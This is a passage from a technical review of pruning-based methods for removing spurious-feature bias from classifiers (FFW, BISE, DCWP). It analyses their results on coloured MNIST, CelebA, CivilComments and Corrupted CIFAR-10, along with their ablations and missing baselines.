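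Fantastic Weights also tests a classifier that detects glasses. The head could not predict gender even from the full network, and the mask changed accuracy only from 98.42% to 98.58%, although it removed 47% of the weights. Ordinary training had apparently not made the network rely on gender for this task, despite the imbalance in the data, so there was little for the search to fix.

Multi-Color MNIST is harder because the left and right halves of the background have separate colours. In the training set, the left colour matches the digit 99% of the time and the right colour 95%. If the two colours vary independently, neither matches in about one image in 2,000. The table gives digit accuracy in per cent for each combination of matching and mismatched colours.

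| Left colour | Right colour | Full network | After FFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0 | 34.57 |
| Matches | Conflicts | 97.7 | 35.17 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 30.37 | 39.86 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 7.68 | 35.85 |
| Mean of the four | | 58.9 | 36.37 |

Mean accuracy falls by more than 22 points, while accuracy on images where both colours conflict rises by 28 points. The subnetwork does about equally well in all four groups, which Nahon and colleagues take as a sign that it no longer relies on the background. The best of the other methods they list reached 24.1% on images where both colours conflict.

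The paper's "unbiased accuracy", the mean of the four groups, is misleading here because it gives half the weight to images with a matching left colour. If all ten colours were equally likely on each side regardless of the digit, both colours would conflict in 81% of images. With those proportions, the full network would score about 19% and the subnetwork about 36%, so FFW would nearly double accuracy, though 36% is still poor for recognising digits. The full network may have learned little about digit shapes, since the background was almost always enough to identify the digit, or the search may have removed useful features along with the colours.

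### The missing baseline

Nahon and colleagues argue that complicated debiasing may be unnecessary, because a network trained in the ordinary way already contains an unbiased subnetwork. On Biased MNIST, however, the 36,000 unbiased digits used to find that subnetwork would be enough to train a good classifier. The paper does not report the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on those digits, or of the original network fine-tuned on them.

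Either baseline would probably match or beat 97.79%. Small convolutional networks routinely exceed 99% on plain MNIST, and random background colours give the network no shortcut to learn. Using the skewed training data, BCon+BBal reached 98.1% at 99% alignment and 97.3% at 99.7% alignment. The search also doesn't clearly take less compute, as it ran for 3 hours and 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The mask's clearest advantage is that it produces a smaller network.

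The outcome is harder to predict for CelebA, because 437 images are very few for training a ResNet-18. The paper also does not include the natural comparison of retraining only the final layer on the same images.

A strong baseline would make FFW less useful, but it would not refute the claim that the subnetwork exists. The mask over filters is better evidence for that claim than the mask over weights. De Moura Matos and colleagues count 531,210 weights but only 240 filters in the Biased MNIST network. With half a million gates and 36,000 labelled images, a search might build a digit recogniser from weights that had served some other purpose, although FFW stayed near chance on networks that had barely started training. With about 240 gates, the search has far less freedom, yet it still reached 97.63%. The original network must therefore have contained filters already useful for recognising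 digits.

The search depends heavily on its unbiased data. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran FFW with a skewed search set at 99% alignment, accuracy fell from the full network's 88.9% to 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Both terms of the objective can hurt the search in that setting. The classification loss rewards the use of colour, just as it rewarded the spurious features in the four-weight example. The penalty can also discourage the use of shape, because a head that recognises the digit can predict its usual colour and be right 99% of the time. By the formula above, digit and colour share 3.21 of a possible 3.32 bits on such data, compared with none on the unbiased set. De Moura Matos and colleagues call the unbiased search set unrealistic and describe FFW's main aim as showing that unbiased subnetworks exist.

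## BISE: a search with the biased training set and group labels

De Moura Matos and colleagues presented Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE) at the 2026 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. To find an unbiased subnetwork, BISE trains the mask only on the same skewed examples that produced the biased network. It offsets the skew by giving examples from rare groups more weight in the loss, so it needs a group label for every training example.

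### Hard gates on whole units

BISE keeps all the original weights and puts a gate on the output of each neuron or filter in the encoder. If $h_i$ is the output of unit *i*, the rest of the network receives

$$\hat h_i = h_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\sigma(m_i/\tau) \ge 0.5\},$$

where $m_i$ is the number that the search adjusts and τ is the temperature. Every gate is fully open or fully closed from the first step, whereas FFW's gates can be partly open until the temperature is low. All the $m_i$ start at zero, exactly on the threshold. The search therefore begins with the complete network, but a small push is enough to close any gate.

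The sigmoid equals 0.5 at $m_i = 0$ whatever the temperature, so the temperature does not affect which gates are open, but it does affect the gradient. The search uses a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the step function, and in the usual form of that estimator, the gradient on $m_i$ includes the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma(1-\sigma)/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, this slope is about 0.25 for gates at both zero and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.01, it is 25 for the gate at zero and 0.005 for the gate at 0.1. Late in the search, gates near the threshold can therefore still switch, while the rest hardly move.

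The search first trains an auxiliary head, like the one in FFW, to predict the spurious attribute. It then trains the gates and the head together, halving the temperature every 10 epochs (passes through the training set). With each halving, the head also trains alone for 50 more epochs. The search stops once the temperature falls below 0.001, which takes ten halvings, or 100 epochs of mask training. For comparison, the original digit classifier took 80 to 100 epochs to train. An optional last step fine-tunes the remaining weights on the same biased data.

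Like FFW, BISE adds a penalty for attribute information to the classification loss, but it computes the penalty only on bias-conflicting examples. *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione, 2023) introduced this restriction to avoid destroying information about the class itself. On digits with 99% alignment, shape and colour share 3.21 bits of information, so penalising colour information also penalises shape information. Among the bias-conflicting images, they share only 0.15 bits, because knowing the digit rules out just one of the ten colours.

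### Equal weight for every group

For data with *C* classes, *C* values of the spurious attribute and a share ρ of bias-aligned examples, the weights in the classification loss are

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{C\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}.$$

De Moura Matos and colleagues derive the weights by scaling each one inversely to the share of examples it covers and adding two conditions. The weights must average 1 over the training set, and all examples must have the same weight if the data are unbiased (ρ = 1/*C*).

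With ten classes at 99% alignment, a bias-aligned example has a weight of 1/9.9, or about 0.10, and a bias-conflicting one has a weight of 9/0.1, or 90. The bias-conflicting examples make up 1% of the data but 90% of the total weight. They would also make up 90% of an unbiased set with ten colours, so on average colour is unrelated to the digit in the weighted loss.

The correction makes the search depend on very few images. At 99% alignment, about 600 of Biased MNIST's 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting, with six or seven for each of the 90 combinations of digit and wrong colour. The weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 740 images, by a standard formula for effective sample size. At 99.7% alignment, each bias-conflicting image has a weight of 300, and the effective sample size is about 220.

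On datasets with four groups, each example's weight is 1/4 divided by its group's share of the training set. This gives the following weights for CelebA and for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The spurious attribute in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. The group sizes come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

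| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 29.3 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 1.8 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 0.61 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 0.57 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 3.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 5.3 |
| CivilComments | Not toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 0.74 |
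| CivilComments | Not toxic, no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 0.45 |

Reweighting has a mixed record when used to train all of a network's weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on CelebA with networks of different widths in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group on the test set. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, because they could memorise the rare examples and keep using the spurious attribute for the others.

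A mask search has much less capacity to memorise examples than training the weights does. On CelebA, BISE trains 3,840 gates in a network with 11.2 million weights, which may be why reweighting works better for masks than it did for wide networks. However, the frozen weights may already have memorised many of the rare examples during ordinary training, and an example the network gets right by memory provides little information about which units to remove.

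### Results on coloured digits

The table gives accuracy on unbiased Biased MNIST images in per cent. Sparsity is the share of parameters removed.

| Bias-aligned training images | Full network | BISE | Sparsity | BISE with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 20.9 | 98.1 |
| 99.5% | 75.1 | 92.2 | 29.9 | 96.3 |
| 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 35.0 | 95.9 |

BISE gets within about five points of FFW's mask over filters at every level, without FFW's 36,000 unbiased images. The few hundred oddly coloured digits in the original training set, once identified by group labels, evidently provided most of what the unbiased search set did.

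De Moura Matos and colleagues also ran the stricter colour test that FFW lacked. They trained a new head to predict colour from the finished subnetwork in the 99% setting, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. The head was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% on the full network. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other colours, readable colour information fell from about 3.1 bits to 2.1. Most of it remains, so the improvement in digit accuracy must come largely from a change in how the final layer uses the encoder's output.

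Some of the remaining error comes from the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output using a stored mean and standard deviation. Removing filters changes the outputs of later layers, so the stored values no longer fit. When the researchers let these values update during the search, accuracy rose to 97.3%, 94.9% and 94.0% at the three levels. They left this step out of the main method so that it would change fewer parameters.

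Fine-tuning adds two to five points, but it is unclear how much pruning contributes to the fine-tuned scores because the paper does not report results for the full network fine-tuned on the same data with the same weighted loss. BCon+BBal, which trains the whole network, matches the fine-tuned subnetwork at 99% alignment and beats it by 1.4 points at each of the other two levels. However, the subnetwork is smaller, and at 99% alignment it needs 21% fewer arithmetic operations per image.

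### The ablation

BISE differs from a plain mask search in its weights and its information penalty. De Moura Matos and colleagues switched each off at 99% alignment, where the full network scores 88.9%.

| Weighted loss | Information penalty | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9 ± 0.7 | 5.8 ± 2.6 |
| Yes | No | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 6.5 |
| No | Yes | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 18.7 ± 0.5 |
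| Yes | Yes | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 20.9 ± 4.4 |

A mask with neither the weighted loss nor the penalty gains 3.0 points over the full network. Weighting the loss adds another 4.1 points. Including the penalty as well adds 0.1, which is well within the variation between runs, and using the penalty on its own lowers accuracy slightly.

The gain in the first row is surprising, since a plain search on skewed data kept every spurious weight in the four-weight example. The researchers chose each mask by its accuracy on unbiased validation data, which may partly explain the gain, because this criterion can favour a good mask even when the loss does not.

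The researchers credit the penalty with making the subnetwork sparser. The effect is clear with the unweighted loss, where sparsity rises from 5.8% to 18.7%. With the weighted loss, sparsity rises only from 18.5% to 20.9%, which is less than the variation between runs. A stronger penalty does not help, because accuracy falls once the penalty starts to dominate the classification loss.

The effect may be small because the penalty has little data. If the search uses batches of 100 images, as the original training did, a batch at this level of alignment contains one bias-conflicting image on average, and mutual information computed from a single image is always zero. The quality of the head also hardly matters, since training it for one epoch at a time instead of 50 gave 95.9%.

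The ablation covers one dataset at one level of alignment, and the penalty could matter more elsewhere. But FFW's results gave no evidence that its penalty improved digit accuracy, and BISE includes a run without the penalty, which FFW lacked. For coloured digits, BISE is in effect a mask search with a group-weighted loss.

### Faces and online comments

On CelebA, the mask raised hair-colour accuracy on unbiased test data from 76.5% to 89.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 91.8%. Before fine-tuning, the subnetwork had 67.6% fewer parameters than the full network and needed less than half the arithmetic. FFW gained about seven points with its small unbiased set. BISE had far more images to learn from, including all 1,387 images of blond men in the training set.

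The weights on CelebA correct for both the link between hair colour and gender and the small number of blond people of either gender. The second correction alone would improve a network that simply predicts "blond" too rarely. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues separated the two corrections when training a whole ResNet-50. Balancing only the classes raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 82.9%, and balancing all four groups raised it to 84.3%. A BISE run with class weights alone would show how much of the 13-point gain comes from correcting the link with gender, but the paper doesn't report one, or the accuracy on blond men.

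The CivilComments results include worst-group accuracy. The experiment uses BERT, a Transformer pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. The mask covers the neurons in BERT's feedforward layers and in its pooler, which prepares the input for the final classifier, but not the attention heads. Removing 26% of the gated neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4%, and fine-tuning the resulting subnetwork raised it to 81.0%. The mask from the last step of the search, chosen without validation data, reached only 67.9%.

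Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 72.0% by training BERT on group-balanced data without pruning, which is the simplest use of the same labels. BISE scored about eight points higher, but comparisons across papers are unreliable here. For group DRO, De Moura Matos and colleagues quote 80.4% from one earlier paper, while Youbi Idrissi's group had measured 69.9%. Class imbalance also matters in this dataset, since the weights favour toxic comments whether or not they mention an identity.

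### Two spurious attributes at once

BISE gains little on Multi-Color MNIST, whose digits have separate left and right background colours. The search uses two auxiliary heads, one for the left colour and one for the right. The table gives digit accuracy in per cent.

| Left colour | Right colour | Full network | BISE | BISE with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
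| Matches | Conflicts | 97.2 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 30.3 | 44.5 | 71.1 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 5.2 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Mean of the four | | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 |

When both colours conflict, the subnetwork's accuracy is still below the 10% expected from random guessing. The mean improves by two points, mostly because the subnetwork relies less on the left colour.

De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that BISE has a higher mean than FFW, which scored 36.4%, but that mean gives too much weight to images with a matching left colour, as it did for FFW. If every colour were equally likely on each side, the full network in this experiment would score about 17%, the BISE subnetwork 19% and the fine-tuned one 27%, all below FFW's 36%.

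The weights in the search have the same problem. For this dataset, the researchers used the weighting from Nahon and colleagues' 2023 method, which gives each of the four rows the same total weight. The left colour still matches the digit in half of the weighted data, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated, so a unit that detects the left colour remains useful to the search. Removing the correlation completely would require putting 81% of the weight on images where both colours conflict with the digit, but only about 30 of the 60,000 training images are of this kind.

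De Moura Matos and colleagues describe interacting spurious attributes as a main limitation of BISE. They say that the pruned subnetwork cannot separate the contributions of the two colours, and that retraining seems to be the only way to make it robust. The 2023 method, which trains a new network without labels for either colour, reached a mean accuracy of 73.1%, and 24.1% when both colours conflicted. They have not tested BISE on data with more than two spurious attributes.

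Other methods that keep the original network frozen have similar problems. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) examines PRISM, which removes spurious attributes from a pretrained model's internal representations. The test images, from the UrbanCars dataset, have two spurious attributes, the background and an accompanying object. Even when experts named both attributes correctly, accuracy on the worst combination reached only 30.7% with one type of classifier and 17.7% with another. The directions representing the two attributes overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions), so removing one attribute left part of the other.

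### Doing without group labels

Labelling the spurious attribute of every training example is expensive, and the labels may contain mistakes. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by giving a random share of the Biased MNIST images a wrong colour label. At 99% alignment, if 10% of the labels are wrong, only about one in eleven of the images that appear to be bias-conflicting really is. The mask still improved on the full network at every noise level they tried, though sometimes only slightly.

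Another version of BISE needs no group labels for the search. It trains a second network of the same design for a single epoch and uses its predictions in place of the spurious attribute. This assumes that a network learns the spurious attribute first. For example, if a 3 appears on the background colour that usually goes with 7, the briefly trained network should predict 7, and the search then records the colour of 7 as the attribute. The rest of the method stays the same.

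On Biased MNIST, using the second network's predictions as group labels gave accuracies of 95.8%, 92.0% and 90.4% at the three levels of alignment, all within half a point of the results with true labels. After one epoch, those predictions closely followed the true colours.

On CelebA, the same procedure reached 87.5%, compared with 89.7% with true labels and 76.5% for the full network. The 87.5% is somewhat inflated because it averages the three best seeds (the random starting points of a run). The second network's predictions also approximate gender less well than they approximate colour. A blond man it misclassifies as dark-haired is correctly separated from the blond women, but a dark-haired woman it classifies correctly is grouped with the dark-haired men.

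A better rule for turning predictions into weights would probably not fix this. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports a failed attempt to learn such a rule for CelebA. A small network received each image's true class and the class probabilities predicted by an ordinarily trained model. It was trained only to find weights that gave the four groups equal totals, and it failed even though the training used the true groups. BISE's stand-ins contain less information than those probabilities, though they come from a model at an earlier stage of training. The 11-point gain on CelebA therefore probably came without balanced groups, and much of it may come from the extra weight on blond people in general.

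## DCWP: a search guided by a biased model's mistakes

The version of BISE without group labels relies on the predictions of a briefly trained second network. Park and colleagues used a similar idea three years earlier in Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), presented at the 2023 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. DCWP trains a second network to be as biased as possible and assumes that the training examples this network gets wrong are bias-conflicting. The mask search then gives these examples extra weight, so nobody has to name the spurious attribute. Two theorems about a linear classifier motivate the method.

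### The two theorems

The classifier resembles the one in the four-weight example but has *D* spurious features, each of which equals the label with probability *p*. Ordinary training has already set the weights, and $\alpha_i$ is the ratio of the *i*-th spurious weight to the reliable one. The mask is random: it keeps the reliable weight with probability $\pi_0$ and the *i*-th spurious weight with probability $\pi_i$. Theorem 1 limits the error rate over random examples and random masks:

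$$\text{error} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\right)^2}{1+4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

The expression inside the inner brackets is the average margin, measured in units of the reliable weight. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities is far from its average. A mistake requires the margin to fall from its average to below zero, so a larger average margin gives a smaller upper bound on the probability of a mistake.

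On test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label, *p* is one half and the spurious terms drop out of the numerator:

$$\text{error} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi_0^2}{1+4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

Keeping a spurious weight therefore lowers the training bound but leaves the test bound unchanged. Park and colleagues call this gap unavoidable and argue that it can let spurious weights survive a sparsity penalty.

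The argument needs the ratios $\alpha_i$ to be positive. In an appendix, Park and colleagues follow the weights during gradient descent on unlimited data. The reliable weight grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of training time. Each spurious weight levels off at ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 1.47 for *p* = 0.95, so the ratio would reach zero only after infinite training. In a simulation with 15 spurious features, the average ratio rose towards 1 as *p* rose from 0.6 to 0.99. A classifier that weighted all 16 features equally would be right on only about 60% of balanced data, and the size of its weights could not be used to tell which feature is reliable.

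Theorem 2 covers a modified search set in which each spurious feature opposes the label with probability φ and otherwise behaves as before. The factor 2*p* − 1 in the training bound then becomes 2*p*(1 − φ) − 1. At φ = 1 − 1/(2*p*) this factor is zero, and the training bound equals the test bound. The table applies the theorem to the four-weight classifier, with three spurious weights of 0.6, *p* = 0.95 and every weight kept.

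| φ | Spurious features agree with the label | Training bound | Test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.15 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 0.62 | 1.37 |
| 0.474 | 50% | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Adding bias-conflicting examples closes the gap by raising the training bound. It does not improve the test bound, and a bound of 1.37 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### What the theorems prove about a search

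The bounds are very loose. With all its weights, the four-weight classifier is wrong on one in 8,000 skewed examples and one in eight balanced ones, while the bounds on those error rates are 0.15 and 1.37. The test bound is never below 0.27, and it is above 1 whenever the squared ratios sum to more than 0.47. Two spurious features with ratios of 0.6 each are enough to push it above 1, and Park and colleagues assume there are many such features.

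A more serious problem is that the theorems compare upper bounds, and a mask with a higher bound may have a lower error rate. If the mask keeps only the reliable weight, the classifier makes no mistakes in training or testing, but its training bound is 1.37 because the denominator counts every spurious weight, even those the mask removes. The mask that keeps everything has a lower bound, although it makes more errors on the training distribution. If the search minimised the error rate instead, with enough data, keeping the spurious weights would offer no advantage.

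In practice, searches minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes this is the logistic loss, which favoured the spurious weights in the four-weight example because they enlarged the margin. Park and colleagues are therefore right that a search on skewed data can keep spurious weights, but their theorems do not prove this, because the theorems are based only on the number of errors and not on the size of the margin.

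Theorem 2 also doesn't explain why a balanced search would remove spurious weights, because at perfect balance the bound is the same whether or not the mask keeps them. Cross-entropy does explain it, since each spurious weight in the example raised the loss on balanced data. The balance doesn't have to be perfect, as the preference switched at 60% agreement, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.37.

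The theorem also alters the features independently, while a real search repeats whole examples in which many spurious features may point to the wrong label together. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover that case, but the loss would probably favor removing spurious weights more strongly. If all three features opposed the label in the same 47% of examples, keeping their weights would give a mean loss of about 0.60, compared with 0.415 when they vary independently.

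### Collecting the mistakes

To apply this idea without group labels, DCWP needs a network that gets the bias-conflicting examples wrong. A fully trained network makes too few mistakes, so Park and colleagues train the second network with generalised cross-entropy, as *Learning from Failure* had done:

$$\ell = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

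The gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. At *q* = 0.7, the value used in the experiments, an example whose label the network assigns a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one at 0.1 keeps only 20%. Examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly therefore dominate its training. If the spurious attribute is the easiest feature to learn, the network learns it early, and the exceptions then have little influence on training. Training lasts 2,000 steps on Colored MNIST and 10,000 on the two face datasets. The training images that the network still misclassifies form the mined set.

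For Corrupted CIFAR-10, the researchers instead mined examples with an existing method that combines a network's predictions from successive epochs, so the results on that dataset do not test generalised cross-entropy.

### Training the mask

The main network first goes through ordinary training, usually for 10,000 steps. DCWP then freezes its weights and gives each one a logit, which starts at 1.5, a keep-probability of about 0.82. The search draws one random mask per step with the Gumbel method and runs for 2,000 steps. Its objective has three terms:

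$$L = L_{\text{weighted}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{align}} + \lambda\sum_i |l_i|.$$

The first term is 80 times the mean cross-entropy on the mined set plus the mean cross-entropy on all other examples. If the mined set contained exactly the bias-conflicting examples, they would receive about 99% of the weight. In an unbiased set with ten colours, they would receive 90%, which corresponds to a factor of 9 instead of 80. But Park and colleagues implement the term by oversampling, and their description could also mean that each mined image appears 80 times as often as any other. In that case, the 249 bias-conflicting images in the most skewed Colored MNIST set would make up only about 27% of the draws.

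The second term is a contrastive loss, which compares the network's internal representations of different examples. It falls when an example's representation moves closer to those of chosen partners and further from those of other examples. For an example *i* with partners $P_i$ and a comparison set $A_i$, it is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A_i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

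Each *z* is the encoder's output for one example, scaled to length 1, so the product $z_i\cdot z_j$ is a cosine similarity. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose the comparison set contains one partner and one other example, and τ is 0.5. If example *i* has a similarity of 0.2 to its partner and 0.9 to the other example, the loss is 1.62. Swapping the two similarities lowers the loss to 0.22.

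DCWP pairs examples of the same class across the suspected bias. It pairs each mined example with all other training examples of its class, and each remaining example with only the mined examples of its class. On Colored MNIST, the loss pulls a 3 in its usual colour towards 3s in unusual colours. It also pushes that 3 away from other digits in their usual colours, including other 3s, so that a shared colour no longer keeps them close.

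A calculation in the appendix illustrates the problem this term addresses, using the linear model with an untrained encoder that preserves angles between examples. With 15 spurious features and *p* = 0.95, the expected similarity is 0.82 between two training examples of the same class, but only 0.06 between a training example and a test example of that class from balanced data. Masking out the spurious features would raise both similarities to 1.

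The third term, the sparsity penalty, uses the absolute value of each logit, so it pulls the logit of a useless weight down to zero, the threshold for removal, but no further. The search still removed about 90% of the weights on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% bias-conflicting images.

Finally, DCWP fine-tunes the surviving weights with the same weighted and contrastive losses. MRM, the 2021 method, instead resets the surviving weights to their starting values before training them again. Park and colleagues also tried DCWP's search with a reset and 3,000 steps of retraining. This performed better than ordinary training but worse than 1,000 steps of fine-tuning without a reset.

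Oversampling carries the same risk of memorisation as reweighting. Park and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely during the mask search, because the mask changes randomly at every step and the sparsity penalty limits how many weights remain. This is plausible, although DCWP trains about 1.3 million logits in the digit network, far more than the few thousand gates in BISE. The argument does not apply to fine-tuning, which adjusts the surviving weights directly on the same few examples.

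### Results at different levels of bias

The main experiments also use Biased FFHQ, a set of portrait photographs labelled as young or old. Its training set has 19,104 images of young women and older men, and 96 of older women and young men. The table gives percentage accuracy on unbiased test images for the first two datasets and on bias-conflicting test images for Biased FFHQ. All DCWP scores were measured after fine-tuning.

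| Dataset | Bias-conflicting training images | Ordinary training | MRM | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 62.36 | 60.98 | 93.41 |
| | 1% | 81.73 | 80.42 | 95.98 |
| | 2% | 89.33 | 89.31 | 97.16 |
| | 5% | 95.22 | 95.23 | 98.02 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.02 | 23.92 | 35.90 |
| | 1% | 28.00 | 27.77 | 41.56 |
| | 2% | 34.63 | 33.53 | 49.01 |
| | 5% | 45.66 | 47.00 | 56.17 |
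| Biased FFHQ | 0.5% | 52.25 | 54.75 | 60.35 |

DCWP gains 31 points on the most skewed digits and about 3 on the least skewed, where there is little left to gain. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it gains 10 to 14 points at every level of skew. EnD, an earlier method that trains the whole network using labels of the spurious attribute, reached 84.32% on the most skewed digits and 59.80% on Biased FFHQ.

The results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 can also be compared unusually directly with BISE's. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data with the same proportions, and the two papers' baselines differ by at most 1.5 points. With true group labels and fine-tuning, BISE reached 34.18%, 42.44%, 50.53% and 57.22%, from the most to the least skewed set. DCWP is within two points of each score without using group labels in training.

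Before fine-tuning, BISE's subnetworks scored 21.94% and 23.14% on the two most skewed sets, no better than the full networks. The whole gain there therefore came from fine-tuning. DCWP's table doesn't show whether the same is true of DCWP, because it has no scores from before fine-tuning. The only evidence from before fine-tuning is a plot of representations on Colored MNIST, in which pruning alone made images group more by digit and less by colour.

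The experiments also used information that someone without group labels might lack. During fine-tuning on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues set the extra weight on mined examples to 10, 30, 50 or 80, depending on the true share of bias-conflicting images. On Biased FFHQ, they report the model with the best unbiased accuracy, and measuring that requires a balanced set of images.

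### MRM on biased data

Park and colleagues list MRM among the methods that use no group labels and describe its search as using the standard cross-entropy loss. Earlier reruns left open how well this practical version works. In Park and colleagues' results on Colored MNIST, it never beat ordinary training by more than 0.01 points.

A second group, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023), ran MRM on the same three datasets in *REST* and found much the same. Across the two papers' 16 comparisons on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, MRM changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +1.9 points, averaging about −0.1. Each group was promoting its own method, but their agreement makes poor tuning a less likely explanation. The results also fit the four-weight example.

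Biased FFHQ is an apparent exception, where MRM raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images by 2.5 points in Park and colleagues' experiment and from 41.8% to 53.5% in Zhao and colleagues'. But random guessing between two classes would score 50%, so even the larger gain leaves the network close to chance on these images.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, REST, trains a sparse network from scratch and gives bias-conflicting examples more weight. On Colored MNIST, REST beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 2.6 points, while RigL, a standard way to train sparse networks, scored about 4 to 10 points below ordinary training. Making a network sparse evidently does not remove its reliance on colour unless the loss discourages that reliance.

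### How much pruning contributes

DCWP changes both the mask and the losses used to train the weights, so its total gain overstates the effect of pruning. On CelebA, Park and colleagues include a control that fine-tunes the full network with the same losses. The table also includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong.

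| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.02 | 97.80 |
| DCWP's losses without pruning | 67.85 | 95.89 |
| JTT | 76.80 | 93.98 |
| DCWP | 79.30 | 94.50 |

The losses account for about 21 of the 32 points gained, and pruning for the other 11. However, JTT, which also reweights mistakes but does not prune, scores nine points higher than the unpruned control. Pruning's share might therefore be much smaller against a better-tuned control, perhaps closer to the 2.5 points that separate DCWP from JTT.

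A more detailed ablation uses Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images:

| Pruning | Weighted loss | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 43.10 |
| Yes | For the mask only | No | 50.29 |
| No | Yes | No | 73.20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.28 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.79 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.96 |

With both losses, pruning raises accuracy from 79.28% to 87.96%, removing about two-fifths of the remaining errors. The losses without pruning provide 36 of the 45 points gained overall. In the second row, the search uses the weighted loss to find the mask, but the weights are then trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and accuracy reaches only 50.29%. A mask from a corrected search apparently helps little if the weights are then trained on skewed data without correction.

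These differences are larger than they would be in the main experiment because Park and colleagues used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, to get a weaker starting point. With the main experiment's optimiser, ordinary training scored 81.73% on the same data and DCWP scored 95.98%, a total gain of 14 points that the paper doesn't break down.

The ablation also lacks a control for sparsity itself. Removing the same share of weights with a random or magnitude mask, followed by the same fine-tuning, would show how much the choice of weights matters. The closest experiment uses GraSP, which prunes a network before training to preserve its gradients. At 90% sparsity on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% bias-conflicting images, GraSP reached 44.21%, slightly below the full network's 45.66%, while DCWP reached 60.24%. (The main results give DCWP 56.17% on the same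 data.) But GraSP's network apparently did not train with the weighted and contrastive losses, so this comparison again mixes their effect with that of the mask.

### How accurate the mined set must be

Precision and recall measure the quality of the mined set. Precision is the share of mined examples that are bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting examples that were mined. Park and colleagues compared their usual mining methods with a simpler one, which takes the examples that a network gets wrong when its ordinary training is stopped early. All values in the table are percentages. In the Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, 1% of images are bias-conflicting.

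| Dataset | Mining method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on bias-conflicting images | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Usual | 85.97 | 74.89 | 35.99 | 41.56 |
| | Early stopping | 19.71 | 79.53 | 29.75 | 36.21 |
| Biased FFHQ | Usual | 30.61 | 31.25 | 60.35 | 79.60 |
| | Early stopping | 20.18 | 28.39 | 56.90 | 78.20 |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, early stopping found slightly more of the 442 bias-conflicting images but also wrongly flagged about 1,400 others. Precision fell by 66 points and unbiased accuracy by about five. Since recall rose, the false positives must have caused the loss of accuracy. The simpler method still beat ordinary training by eight points and kept about 60% of DCWP's gain. It kept nearly as large a share of the gain on bias-conflicting images in Biased FFHQ.

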